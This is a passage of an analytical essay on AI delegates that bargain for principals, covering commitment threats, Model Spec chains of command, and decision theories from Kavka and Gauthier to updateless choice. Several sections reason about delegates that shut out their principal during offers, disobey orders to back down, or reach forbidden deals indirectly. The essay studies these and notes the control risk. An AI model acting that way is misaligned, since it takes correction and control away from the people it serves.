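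A principal that cares only about units still has a good reason to give the instruction. If half of all counterparties give way to a delegate that will refuse, a working instruction brings this principal 1.5 units on average, compared with 1 without it. So every principal gives the instruction, and the delegate learns nothing from it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that its principal values its word is

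(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2,

which is what the delegate believed before. Refusing is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units on average, so the delegate accepts.

The instruction would be more informative if fewer of the principals that care only about units gave it:

| Share of these principals that give the instruction | Chance that the delegate's principal values its word | Average value of refusing | Delegate's choice |
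|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 0.4 | Accept |
| Half | 33% | 0.67 | Accept |
| A quarter | 50% | 1 | Either |
| None | 100% | 2 | Refuse |

The delegate refuses only if the share is below a quarter. But if delegates did refuse, all of these principals would gain by giving the instruction, so it would stop being informative.

A delegate could learn more from conduct that is costly to fake, such as its principal having once given up money to keep a promise that nobody else knew about. It could also trust an instruction that no counterparty will discover. A secret instruction can't improve an offer, and a principal that cares only about units would lose 1 unit by it whenever a low split arrived, so only principals that value their word would give one. But the counterparty, unaware of the instruction, would put the chance of a refusal at one in five and offer the low split. The delegate therefore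 has good reason to believe the instruction only when it can't help in bargaining.

### When an honest description is best

Dube's theorem on delegated play, mentioned earlier, explains why honesty is best in the secret case. A principal describes what it wants to a proxy, which is a program that turns each possible description into an action. An action is *reachable* if some description would produce it. The theorem then says:

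largest gain from a false description = value of the best reachable action − value of the action that an honest description produces

The reachable actions are exactly those that some description would lead the proxy to take, so a principal deciding what to tell its proxy is choosing among them. If an honest description already leads to the best of these actions, as it does with a loyal proxy, the principal gains nothing by lying.

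For example, suppose a client values an item at 200 in an auction where the winner pays its own bid and the only rival is equally likely to bid anything from 0 to 300. A bid of *b* wins with probability *b*/300 and earns 200 − *b* if it wins, so the best bid is 100, which earns 33.3 on average. If the proxy bids whatever value the client reports, an honest client earns nothing and could earn 33.3 on average by reporting a value of 100. A proxy that looks for the best bid would turn an honest report of 200 into a bid of 100, and the client could not improve on that by lying.

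The theorem assumes that the proxy always turns the same description into the same action, that the other proxies do not change their play, and that the platform follows its published rules. Dube leaves aside settings where the power to commit is limited. The purpose of a commitment instruction is to change what the counterparty does, so the theorem gives the principal no reason to be honest before the offer arrives.

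Dube gives an example of how much can depend on the other side's response. Two agents each choose stag or hare. Hare always earns 3, while stag earns 4 if the other agent also chooses it and 0 if not. An agent whose opponent is certain to choose hare loses nothing if it can no longer choose stag. But if neither agent can choose stag, they can't each earn 4. Removing an option does harm here because what each agent earns depends on what the other chooses. In the four-unit bargain, removing the option of accepting low splits can help for the same reason.

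After a low split arrives, the counterparty has moved and the theorem applies again. If the delegate would refuse the split after an honest description but accept it after a different one, the principal gains 1 unit by giving the different one. The principal might say that it is short of cash, or that the commitment was only a test.

Dube's second theorem generalises this point. If a constraint pushes the proxy away from the best reachable action, then either the principal gains by misdescribing itself or that action is no longer reachable. Dube tested this on 25 commercial language models from five companies, using the auction above with several values. Each model was told to maximise its client's expected gain, and a cap unknown to the model then reduced any bid above 40. With a value of 200, the cap reduced the ideal bid of 100 to 64, but a client could restore it to 100 by reporting a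 value of about 380. Clients gained by exaggerating with every model, and for seventeen of the models the best report averaged 1.76 times the true value.

A principal can try to evade a commitment instruction in the same way. If some wording would still get the delegate to accept a low split, a principal that has just been offered one has a reason to look for that wording.

### The instruction as an order

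A delegate can also read the instruction as an order that settles the matter. It still believes that its principal, faced with a low split, would rather have 1 unit than nothing, but it follows the policy the principal already chose rather than the principal's current ranking of outcomes.

Good employees often have this attitude. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, an essay about how to control artificial general intelligence, describes an employee who is quite certain that the boss longs for a vacation but still doesn't clear the boss's schedule for a month without asking. The essay recommends AI systems that learn what people mean by their instructions and follow them, without guessing at deeper wishes.

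OpenAI's rules for its models, published as the Model Spec, are similar in this respect. They set out a chain of command that puts OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow this chain even when people might dislike the result in a given case.

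OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German technology article, preferences that a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions from the same or a higher level. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage saying that when users might decide differently after more thought, the model may point out what they have overlooked but may not treat its forecast of their eventual decision as a decision.

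A faithful delegate backs down from its threat because it predicts that its principal would now take the 1 unit. Under OpenAI's rules, this prediction doesn't count as permission.

However, the rules also encourage the delegate to ask for permission. Mowshowitz reports that a model should check with the user if it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection. An earlier edition of the rules, from October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), covers the limits that a user and a model agree on for a task. The model must keep to these limits even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's best interest, but it should tell the user if wider limits would lead to much better results. A delegate that followed this advice after being offered a low split would ask its principal for permission to accept, and the principal would say yes. So the instruction should also forbid the delegate to ask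 while an offer is open.

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, puts more weight on judgment. It is the company's "final authority" on how it wants its model Claude to think and behave, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) emphasises that the document gives the reasons behind the company's intentions. Mowshowitz contrasts its focus on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. This approach could lead a delegate to keep a commitment, since a person of good character keeps their word, or to abandon it, if the delegate decides that a considerate representative would spare its principal a pointless loss. The principal can probably make the delegate more likely to keep the commitment by explaining why it wants the delegate to refuse. Both companies warn that their models do not always behave as these documents describe.

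### The instruction as a penalty

The delegate might instead add the instruction to its goal by subtracting *k* units whenever it accepts a low split. Accepting a low split is then worth 1 − *k*, while refusing is still worth 0 and accepting a high split is still worth 3. The delegate refuses low splits if *k* is more than 1. A counterparty that knows this offers the high split, and the principal gets 3 units. With *k* set at 2, the delegate has the same distorted objective described at the start, in which accepting a low split was worth −1.

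The size of the penalty also determines when the delegate makes exceptions. In the earlier example, one negotiation in five is an emergency in which accepting a low split is worth 10 units. A penalty of 2 makes the delegate refuse low splits on ordinary days and accept them in emergencies, while a penalty of 11 makes it refuse them every time. If only the delegate can tell which days are emergencies, the penalty of 2 brings the principal an average of 3.4 units. A promise to pay a third party 2 units leads to the same choices but averages only 3.2, because the principal has to pay the third party, whereas the penalty exists only in the delegate's objective and nobody pays it.

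The principal should leave some room for error when setting the penalty. If the delegate mistakenly thinks that a low split is worth 2.5 units, a penalty of 2 won't stop it from accepting. But a larger penalty also blocks more exceptions the principal would want.

No value of *k* lets the delegate distinguish defiance from a commitment that has lost its purpose. If a regulator has banned the high split, refusing a low one can't produce a better offer, but the delegate would still refuse because the 1 unit at stake is less than the penalty. The principal would have to exclude such cases when defining what counts as yielding.

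### Whether these delegates are still faithful

A faithful delegate follows its principal's ranking of outcomes unless told otherwise, so a delegate that reads the instruction as an order is still faithful. If asked, it will say that 1 unit is better for its principal than nothing, and that it refused because the principal told it to. A delegate with a penalty in its goal ranks refusing above accepting. Unless the principal really does value keeping its word at *k* units, it would disagree with that ranking, and the delegate is not faithful because its objective is distorted.

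Dube's definition of loyalty leads to a similar result. A proxy can be loyal even if its actions are restricted, as long as it picks the allowed action that is best for its principal. A delegate under orders never to accept a low split can therefore be loyal. But a delegate under orders to refuse everything would also pass this weak test, so the principal still has to choose a good order. Dube likewise observes that a principal has no reason to lie to a proxy that does the same thing whatever the principal says, but that such a proxy is useless.

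One might object that the difference is only verbal. Economists can describe almost any consistent pattern of choices as the pursuit of some goal, and a delegate that obeys an order without exception looks just like one with an enormous penalty for disobeying. In an ordinary deal, a counterparty has equally good reason to offer the high split to either delegate.

The difference appears when circumstances change. This table assumes a penalty of 2 units and, for the delegate that treats the instruction as evidence, a principal that values its word with a probability of only 20 percent:

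| Situation | Instruction as evidence | Instruction as order | Instruction as penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary low split arrives | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| An emergency makes the low split worth 10 units | Accepts | Refuses, unless the order has an exception | Accepts |
| The principal withdraws the instruction after a low split | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses, unless the penalty ends too |

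The last row matters most. If the delegate still refuses after the principal withdraws its instruction, the principal has lost control of the delegate. The principal can avoid this by making the penalty end when it withdraws the instruction, but it can then undo the commitment as easily as an order.

The delegates may also differ in how they treat indirect routes to a deal. If the penalty applies only to the delegate's own acceptances, the delegate could let another agent accept the low split, which brings the principal 1 unit and avoids the penalty. If the penalty applies no matter who accepts, the delegate would be willing to spend up to 1 unit of its principal's money to stop a colleague from accepting. A delegate that follows an order has to consider what the order was for, and is less likely to make either mistake. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has revised its rules to tell models not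 to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly.

An order is also more honest. If the principal will want the 1 unit on Friday, "Keeping this commitment is what I want" is misleading as a description of their preferences, though it can be true as a statement of what they want the delegate to do. A principal who gives an order doesn't need to deceive the delegate, and a capable delegate may be hard to deceive.

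### Exceptions that nobody wrote

A delegate that takes its instruction as an order must still interpret it. In its October 2025 edition, OpenAI tells models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and to set aside instructions that seem to be mistakes. A delegate could use this advice to argue itself out of a threat:

1. My principal told me to refuse low splits in order to get high offers.
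2. This counterparty has made a low offer anyway.
3. Refusing it will not produce a high one.
4. So my principal can't have meant the instruction to cover this case.

The argument would excuse the delegate every time anyone defied the threat. Its last step is wrong. The principal wanted the counterparty to expect a refusal, and the counterparty can expect one only if the delegate will refuse after a low offer. The instruction was therefore meant to apply when a low offer arrives.

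The spirit of an instruction can still justify a real exception, such as the regulator's price cap. The delegate can identify these exceptions by asking what the principal would have wanted before the counterparty moved.

The passage that Mowshowitz quotes doesn't say which of a principal's conflicting wishes deserves more weight after a threat has failed. A delegate could justify backing down from a threat made in anger by citing the passage's example of a user who might regret an angry email, or justify holding firm by citing its example of a user who might see that the harder choice better serves their deeper commitments.

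The principal can reduce the doubt by writing down that it has foreseen the problem:

> Refuse every low split until 31 March. I expect some counterparties will make low offers anyway, and that I will then prefer the 1 unit to nothing. You should still refuse, because I get better offers when people know you will. Don't accept a low offer because you think I would want you to by then, and don't ask me for permission while an offer is open.

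With this wording, the instruction is no evidence that the principal values keeping its word, since the principal admits that it will want the unit. But the wording makes the order much clearer, because the delegate can no longer suppose that the principal forgot about low offers or overlooked what it would lose by refusing them. The explanation therefore helps only if the delegate treats the instruction as an order.

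### Who can release the delegate

Some commitments give the principal a reason to back out once the other side has done its part. Suppose a supplier can make goods for 1 unit that are worth 3 to the principal, and the delegate promises to pay 2 units after delivery. If the supplier believes the promise, it delivers and each side gains 1 unit. Once the goods have arrived, the principal would be 2 units better off not paying. A delegate that considered only that gain would not pay, and a supplier that foresaw this would not deliver.

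The supplier can release the delegate from the promise, because the delegate owes it the money. It will usually do so only in return for something. If it urgently needs cash, for instance, it might take 1.5 units today instead of 2 next month, and both sides would be better off. This power doesn't weaken the promise, because it belongs to the party that loses if the delegate doesn't pay. The delegate's rule can simply be to keep the promise unless the supplier, knowing the facts and acting freely, agrees to release it.

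A threat has no such safeguard, because nobody in the four-unit bargain has a reason to object to releasing the delegate from it. The counterparty would always be happy to grant a release, and if its consent counted, every low offer would come with one. The principal is the only other party that could release the delegate, and it gains 1 unit by doing so.

The principal can revoke its order to refuse low splits without giving anyone a claim against it. It can also revoke its order to pay the supplier, but the supplier still has a claim and may be able to enforce it in court.

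It may help to let the delegate back down only when the principal orders it to. A delegate that acts on its own prediction of the principal's wishes can release itself at once, with none of the obstacles that protect a contract from renegotiation. If it has to wait for a new order, the principal may be asleep, busy or too late to give one. Let *r* be the chance that the principal steps in before a low offer expires. The delegate then refuses with probability 1 − *r*. The counterparty prefers to make a high offer only if this probability is above two thirds, so the threat works if *r* is below one third. The counterparty will try to raise *r* by leaving its offer open or by contacting the principal directly.

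The delegate also has to know who is speaking, because a counterparty could forward a forged message in which the principal agrees to the low split. In the October 2025 edition, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless someone with authority has delegated it, so such a message wouldn't release the delegate from its commitment. A cautious principal could also require a signature or a password.

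A principal doesn't need to be able to release its delegate at every moment. It could keep the right to withdraw the instruction whenever no offer is open, and give up that right from the time an offer arrives until the delegate answers it. Between deals, it could still respond to a new regulation or a change of strategy. As in Merzoni's model of competing firms, openly changing the terms before the other side moves doesn't weaken the commitment, but something has to stop the principal from changing them afterwards.

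### Orders to ignore later orders

The principal can also revoke a second order meant to protect the first, such as "Ignore anything I say about low splits while an offer is open." In OpenAI's October 2025 edition, a later message replaces an earlier one from the same level of authority if the two conflict. Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 revision with an older version and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". A principal that wants the 1 unit can therefore cancel the second order and then the first. A third order to protect the second would have the same weakness.

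The chain of command offers a better solution, because users cannot override developers. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told a mathematics tutor to give hints and never the full solution. When a student tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and solve the problem, it should keep giving hints. A student who chooses such a tutor has therefore made a commitment that they can't undo when they become impatient.

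A negotiation service could offer its customers something similar. The customer would choose a minimum price and an end date, and the service would enter both as developer instructions. If the customer asked the delegate during the talks to take less, it would refuse. Dube's theorem implies a further condition, that no description of the situation could lead the delegate to accept.

The customer could still ask the service to change the setting, perhaps for a fee. This is the renegotiation problem again, with the service as the third party. The service has a better reason to refuse than the charity in the earlier examples, because it has other customers, and counterparties would stop believing any of its delegates if they learned that it granted such requests. A firm that builds its own delegate is both developer and user, so it doesn't have this protection unless it gives someone else control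 of the developer instructions.

Teaching a delegate to disregard its principal also has dangers. Mowshowitz welcomes a new section of OpenAI's rules that requires models to support human oversight and accept correction and shutdown. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* warns against agents that limit their own ability to receive new instructions, like an employee who switches off their phone so the boss can't interfere with a plan. A delegate that shuts out its principal while an offer is open does much the same, but for a shorter time and with the principal's prior consent.

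This conflict is smaller than it looks, because the threat can still work if the delegate obeys an order to stop. If the principal shuts the delegate down after the other side offers a low split, no one accepts the offer and the principal gets nothing, as it would after a refusal. The threat fails only if the principal can then accept the offer itself or send a new delegate without the instruction. So the delegate can obey every order to stop without weakening the threat, as long as neither the principal nor anyone else acting for it can accept a low split while the offer is open. A firm could arrange this by requiring any deal below 3 units to be signed by an outsider who has a reason to refuse.

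## Can a delegate rationally keep a costly commitment without having different goals?

A delegate that refuses low splits under orders can still think that refusing is a bad idea. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that a delegate with exactly its principal's goals could see refusing as rational. In their view, the temptation to back down comes from how the delegate chooses. A faithful delegate picks the best available action at each moment. Another delegate might rank every outcome the same way but choose a whole plan and follow it, even when the plan requires turning down the 1 unit.

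### Intending what one will have no reason to do

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. It can't bluff, because its rival would probably learn the truth through leaks or spies. Kavka argues that the nation would be right to form this intention, because doing so would very likely prevent the attack without harming anyone. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people.

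The paradox is that a rational and good agent can't form the intention to retaliate, because it knows that it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate and would act on them. Kavka calls such an agent "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". It could form the intention only by corrupting itself, perhaps through re-education, until it was willing to retaliate. Kavka compares this to handing the decision to a vengeful person or an automatic machine. A principal that gives its delegate a distorted objective does something similar on a small scale.

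Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) shows that the problem doesn't depend on morality or threats. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects the intention, the money arrives in the morning, and the person is then free to change their mind about drinking. The contract rules out tricks such as hypnosis or hiring a hitman to kill the person if they don't drink.

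A million dollars is worth a day's illness. But by the afternoon the money will have arrived or not, and drinking the toxin will only make the person ill. Someone who expects to reason this way tomorrow doesn't really intend to drink it. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe. *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide though not universal agreement that an ordinary rational agent couldn't form the intention just by deciding to.

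In the four-unit bargain, the counterparty has the role of the scanner. The principal benefits if the counterparty detects that the delegate intends to refuse low splits, but gains nothing if the delegate actually refuses one. An important difference is that the person with the toxin already has the million when the time comes to drink, whereas a delegate facing a low split has gained nothing from its threat.

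### Choosing afresh at each step

The orthodox answer rests on two assumptions, which Holton sets out in *Strength of Will* (2009) when discussing the philosopher Michael Bratman. The first, the *linking principle*, is that a rational agent doesn't form an intention it already thinks it should abandon when the time comes. The second is that what an agent should do at any moment depends on how it ranks its options at that moment. Philosophers call an agent that follows both rules *sophisticated*. It predicts what it will prefer later and adopts only plans it will then want to carry out.

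A faithful delegate without instructions chooses this way, so it accepts the low split. It also can't sincerely intend beforehand to refuse one. The main rival theories keep the linking principle but deny that only the agent's present ranking counts.

### Gauthier's two answers

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) starts with two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. Both would do better by helping each other harvest. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by returning the neighbour's help. If this farmer always does whatever is best from that point on, they won't return it. The neighbour can work this out, so both harvest alone.

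Gauthier concludes that the farmer is reasoning badly. He argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the opportunities it opens up. A farmer who treats promises as binding when he deliberates can sincerely promise to help, and so receives help.

Gauthier sees no reason to adopt a theory on which rationality is self-defeating when another is available. He therefore rejects the view that the farmer benefits from becoming irrational but would still be irrational to return the help, though he accepts that this view is consistent. For the same reason, he would drink the toxin. If there were no easier way to win the million, it would be worth spending the night tied to a couch with a tube in one's mouth to deliver the toxin in the morning, but making up one's mind to drink it achieves the same result without the bad night.

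In earlier work, Gauthier called an agent that reasons like this a *constrained maximiser*. It cooperates with others who are disposed to do the same, even when it would gain more by cheating them. Gauthier also used to argue that carrying out a failed threat is rational if making the threat offered the best prospects and the agent foresaw that it might fail. If half of all counterparties give way, a plan to refuse low splits offers the principal better prospects than accepting every offer. The delegate knew that some counterparties would make low offers anyway, so under Gauthier's earlier theory it refuses them.

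*Assure and Threaten* withdraws this defence. Under the new test, an agent should keep a commitment only if doing so leaves it at least as well off as it would have been with no commitment. Refusing the low split leaves the principal with 0. With no commitment, the counterparty would have offered the same split, the delegate would have accepted it, and the principal would have 1. So the delegate should accept. The delegate can foresee this, so it can't sincerely make the threat.

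Promises usually pass the test. In the earlier example, a supplier delivers goods worth 3 units to the principal because the delegate has promised to pay 2 afterwards. The principal gains 1 unit after the payment, and would have gained nothing without the promise because the supplier wouldn't have delivered. The delegate therefore pays, although its principal would be 2 units better off if it didn't. Unlike a promise, which an agent has to keep after it has worked, a threat has to be carried out after it has failed. Gauthier thinks the failure matters because the agent learns from it that making the threat was a mistake.

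Under the test, a person may break a foolish promise but not one that is merely expensive. Someone who offers $100 for an object that is worth $100 to them must pay, even if they later realise that the seller would have taken $50. But someone who promises to meet a friend no matter what, forgetting that they need the time to prepare for a vital interview, may break the promise.

Gauthier admits that the test also blocks some promises worth making. In one version of the harvest, exchanging help gives the farmer an 80 percent chance of 8 and a 20 percent chance of 0. A promise to return help is therefore worth 6.4 on average, compared with 5 from harvesting alone. But if the farmer is unlucky, they would have done better never to promise, so under the test they need not keep the promise. The neighbour then expects only 8 from helping, less than the 9 from harvesting alone, and does not help.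 If the promise had been unconditional, the neighbour would have expected 10 and helped.

Gauthier's remedy is to apply the test to whole policies. A firm with a policy of retaliating against price cuts should compare its position with the one it would be in if it had never had the policy. Suppose a delegate has 100 separate bargains, and no counterparty learns how the others went. As before, refusing every low split earns roughly 150 units, compared with 100 for accepting everything. Even in the last bargain, refusing usually leaves the principal better off than if the delegate had never had the policy. The delegate therefore refuses, even though there are no later bargains in which a reputation could help.

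But if fewer than 34 counterparties gave way, the policy has earned less than 100 units, and under the test, the delegate should accept in the last bargain. A policy also can't include what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, which would lose more if carried out than the whole policy could gain. Here the policy gains about 50 units overall, so the delegate shouldn't refuse a deal if refusing would lose its principal several hundred.

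### Resolute choice and regret

In 1990, Edward McClennen defended a simpler rule called *resolute choice*. If a plan was the best one at the start and nothing unforeseen has happened, the agent should carry it out. The principal expected some counterparties to make low offers, so a resolute delegate refuses them. McClennen's argument is practical. A sophisticated agent must either give up such plans or pay for something to bind it, such as a contract with a third party, while a resolute agent gets the plans' benefits without that expense.

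McClennen also suggested seeing a plan as a fair bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, objects that the earlier self won't be around to respond if the later self breaks the bargain. Failed threats seem to pose a further problem for McClennen's idea. If a delegate owes a supplier money, its later self already has the goods in return. But if a delegate threatened to refuse a low split and was offered one anyway, its later self has received nothing from the plan, and it's hard to see why that self would have agreed to refuse.

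Bratman agrees in an earlier essay, *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), that plans need some stability, because people have limited time to think and need to predict what they will do. But he rejects resolute choice because it gives past plans too much control. Holton summarizes this complaint by likening a resolute agent to "a machine that is locked into the plan". Being locked in this way is unattractive in a person, but a principal might want it in a delegate that bargains for them.

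Bratman's alternative is a *no-regret condition*: an agent should stick to a plan if it would later be glad it had, and would regret it if it hadn't. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman, 2005) gives the example of someone who resolves to have one glass of wine at dinner so they can work afterwards. At dinner they want a second glass, but know they would regret it later, so it can be rational to keep to one.

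The toxin case is different because, as Alberts points out in *Bratman on Intending*, someone who already has the money won't regret not drinking the toxin. Likewise, a principal that cares only about units won't regret accepting the low split instead of getting nothing. The no-regret condition therefore gives the delegate no reason to refuse the split. It would give one if the principal wanted to settle only because of a passing panic and would soon wish the delegate had held firm.

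Regret may also be an unreliable guide to which plans are worth keeping. Holton describes Yuri, who loves two women and vows lasting commitment to whichever one he is with. He would do better to choose one and stay with her. But if he is easily contented, he won't regret staying or leaving, so he doesn't meet Bratman's condition for sticking to a plan.

Bratman's 2017 essay adds that people may value governing their own lives over time, which can give them another reason to keep a resolution even when tempted. But Bratman treats this as an extra end, which other concerns can outweigh. If the principal has this end, refusing the low split may be what it wants, but if only the delegate has it, the delegate's objective is distorted. Either way, this end doesn't explain how a delegate that cares only about its principal's units could refuse.

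### Choosing a policy before seeing the offer

Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum. An updateless agent considers every possible policy, where a policy is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. It picks the policy with the best average result according to the beliefs it held before it observed anything. It then follows that policy whatever it observes, using its observations only to determine which part of the policy applies.

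As before, refusing low splits is the better policy if more than a third of counterparties give way. In that case, the updateless delegate refuses even after receiving a low split, although it cares only about its principal's units.

An updateless delegate can also handle emergencies that nobody else can observe. Unlike an ordinary faithful delegate, it has no reason to invent them, because it recognizes that a policy of false claims would bring low offers when there is no emergency. If counterparties know how it chooses, it can keep an exception for real emergencies and still receive high offers.

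*Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, reaches similar conclusions through different reasoning. It treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place. If the counterparty predicted the delegate by working through the same procedure, the prediction and the decision will match. The delegate should therefore choose the output that would have the best results in both places. If the output is "refuse", the counterparty will have predicted a refusal and offered the high split.

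One of their examples is a blackmailer who predicts people perfectly and threatens only those who would pay. The theory recommends refusing to pay even after the threat has arrived, because people who would refuse don't receive such threats.

To get high offers from counterparties that respond to threats, a delegate has to judge its policy as if it hadn't yet seen the offer. Suppose it instead accepts a low split because this counterparty has plainly ignored its policy, so refusing can't influence the offer. It will then accept every low split, since each will seem to come from a counterparty that doesn't respond to threats. Counterparties that do respond will predict this and offer low splits too.

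The table applies each theory to a low split and to the supplier's promise. It assumes that half of all counterparties give way, that the principal cares only about units, and that there are no courts or reputations to consider.

| Way of choosing | A low split has arrived | The supplier has delivered and is owed 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Best action from now on | Accept | Don't pay |
| Gauthier's 1994 test for a single commitment | Accept | Pay |
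| Gauthier's 1994 test for a policy over many bargains | Refuse, if the policy has paid off overall | Pay |
| Resolute choice | Refuse | Pay |
| No-regret condition | Accept | Don't pay |
| Updateless decision theory | Refuse | Pay, if the supplier could predict this |

### Knowingly taking the worse outcome

A delegate that refuses the low split knows that its principal will get 0 instead of 1 and that refusing will bring no later benefit. Many people think no rational agent would refuse. Defenders of refusing reply that such delegates earn more over many bargains.

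The critics can accept this, because they agree that a delegate that will refuse is useful, just as the intention to retaliate would be useful to Kavka's nation. They deny that this makes the refusal itself rational. The two sides disagree about whether to judge rationality by single actions or by ways of choosing, and the number of units earned can't settle that. A principal choosing a delegate may not need an answer, because it wants a delegate that will refuse whether or not philosophers would call the refusal rational.

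However, the principal may change its mind when a low offer arrives and order the delegate to accept. An updateless delegate has a reason to disobey. If counterparties know that the principal can call off a refusal, they will make low offers, so a policy of obeying such orders earns less. A delegate that reasons this way could become hard to control even though it is pursuing its principal's goals. A developer can avoid this by making obedience a fixed requirement and letting the delegate choose only among policies that respect it. The threat to refuse low offers then works only if the principal is unlikely to step in.

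### The moment of evaluation

Whether a policy looks good can depend on when the delegate evaluates it. Suppose the delegate first believed that half of all counterparties give way, but learned before the talks that only a quarter do in this industry. Refusing low splits is the best rule across all industries under its original beliefs, but accepting them is better here given what it now knows. An updateless agent can often avoid this problem by choosing a policy that refuses in some industries and accepts in others. It must still evaluate that policy using some set of starting beliefs.

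That choice can reverse the result. Suppose the same company supplies delegates to both sides, and each delegate judges its policy before learning which side it will serve. A delegate is equally likely to end up with the larger or the smaller share, so either split brings its principal 2 units on average, while a refusal brings 0. From this standpoint, the threat to refuse low splits has no benefit and may lose a deal, so the best policy is to accept any split.

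Because a delegate acts on the principal's behalf, it seems right to evaluate its policy from the time it was appointed, using the principal's interests and the information available then. But this follows from the delegate's role, and the general idea of choosing policies doesn't require it.

Gauthier's reason for giving up the defence of threats was also about timing. The agent made the threat because it seemed the best course, and the threat's failure shows that it wasn't. A defender of updateless choice could answer that the delegate never expected every threat to succeed, and that losing a good bet doesn't show the bet was a mistake. Gauthier considers a threat that the agent expected to fail, but still thinks a rational agent must respond to what it has learned. He also concedes that no theory can guarantee that an agent's choices will look best from every point in time.

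### Counterparties that commit first

The counterparty can choose a policy too. It might decide to offer the low split whatever the delegate does, and avoid learning anything about the delegate. The delegate's policy then has no effect on the offer, and the delegate gets 1 unit by accepting and 0 by refusing. But if the delegate makes an exception for such counterparties, other counterparties have a reason to copy them before the delegate settles on its policy.

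If the delegate refuses low splits from anyone who became stubborn to exploit it, this incentive disappears. The counterparty can then expect nothing from being stubborn and 1 unit from offering the high split. But the counterparty could reason the same way and refuse to reward a delegate that became stubborn first. If each side fixes its policy in the hope that the other will adapt, they reach no deal. Choosing policies instead of actions doesn't determine which side should give way.

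A less rigid policy would limit the damage. If the delegate accepts three in ten low splits from stubborn counterparties, each counterparty earns 0.9 units on average, slightly less than the 1 unit from a high offer. Counterparties then gain nothing by being stubborn, and the principal still gets an occasional deal from those that persist.

Gauthier thinks that threats might have no place among fully rational people, and that a rational agent might have a policy of resisting them. This is hard to apply to the four-unit bargain, because each side can describe its own stubbornness as resistance to the other's threat. The delegate can say it is resisting a greedy offer, and the counterparty can say it is resisting a demand for three quarters of the total.

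## Can the counterparty know that the delegate will hold?

A delegate that would refuse every low split gains its principal nothing if the counterparty expects it to give in. In the four-unit bargain, the counterparty makes a high offer only if it thinks the chance that the delegate would refuse a low one is above two thirds. It has to judge this before making an offer, when a delegate that will hold firm may look just like one that won't.

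### Secret instructions

The counterparty may know it is dealing with a delegate but be unable to see the delegate's instruction. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a secret contract between a principal and an agent doesn't work as a commitment in terms of Nash equilibrium outcomes, because the game has the same set of them with or without the contract. The other side can't react to terms it can't see, so the principal should choose the contract that works best against what the other side is going to do anyway.

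In Kolumbus and Nisan's production example, a firm gains by falsely telling its agent that a unit costs 3/8, because the rival cuts its output in response. If the rival can't detect the lie and keeps producing 1/6, the lie lowers the firm's profit from 1/36 to about 1/42.

Katz's result assumes, among other things, that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Without such conditions, terms that a principal adopts only to motivate an agent or share risk can also commit the agent credibly. Similarly, a counterparty might believe that a delegate has a spending limit, even without seeing it, if most firms impose one to prevent fraud.

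The four-unit bargain has two Nash equilibrium outcomes. The delegate accepts a low split in one and a high split in the other. Katz's result therefore allows the high split, although that outcome isn't subgame-perfect. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2004) shows that a secret contract can support such outcomes in sequential games, as long as nobody renegotiates it after play begins.

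In an earlier version of the paper, Koçkesen and Ok use a bargain much like this one. The principal can hire a delegate on a tough contract, which pays it for refusing a low split or accepting a high one, or on a weak contract, which pays it for accepting either. The counterparty sees only whether there is a delegate. With the payoffs of the four-unit bargain, there are two kinds of equilibrium:

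- The counterparty thinks a tough contract is likely enough and offers the high split. The principal gets 3 units minus the cost of the delegate.
- The counterparty would expect a weak contract and offer the low split even if it met a delegate. The principal doesn't hire one and gets 1 unit.

Koçkesen and Ok find the first kind more reasonable. A principal who pays for a delegate and gives it a weak contract would have done better without the delegate, so the counterparty should take the delegate's presence as a sign of a tough contract. This inference is much weaker for AI delegates, because they can be cheap and people also use them to save time. Hidden incentives also hurt the responders in Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment.

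A secret threat is also fragile if some counterparties make low offers regardless:

| Secret instruction | Principal gets after a high offer | Principal gets after a low offer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse low splits | 3 | 0 |
| Accept either split | 3 | 1 |

The soft instruction is never worse for the principal, and it is better whenever a low offer arrives. The principal will therefore choose it in secret, and counterparties that work this out will offer the low split.

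Occasional inspection can fix this. Let *q* be the share of counterparties that give way to a commitment they believe in, and λ the chance that one of them sees the instruction before making its offer. A principal that secretly switches to the soft instruction gains 1 unit from every counterparty that offers low regardless, but loses 2 whenever one of the others sees the switch. The tough instruction is at least as good if

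2λ*q* ≥ 1 − *q*.

If half of all counterparties give way, λ must be at least one half. If nine tenths do, one inspection in eighteen is enough.

### Imperfect observation

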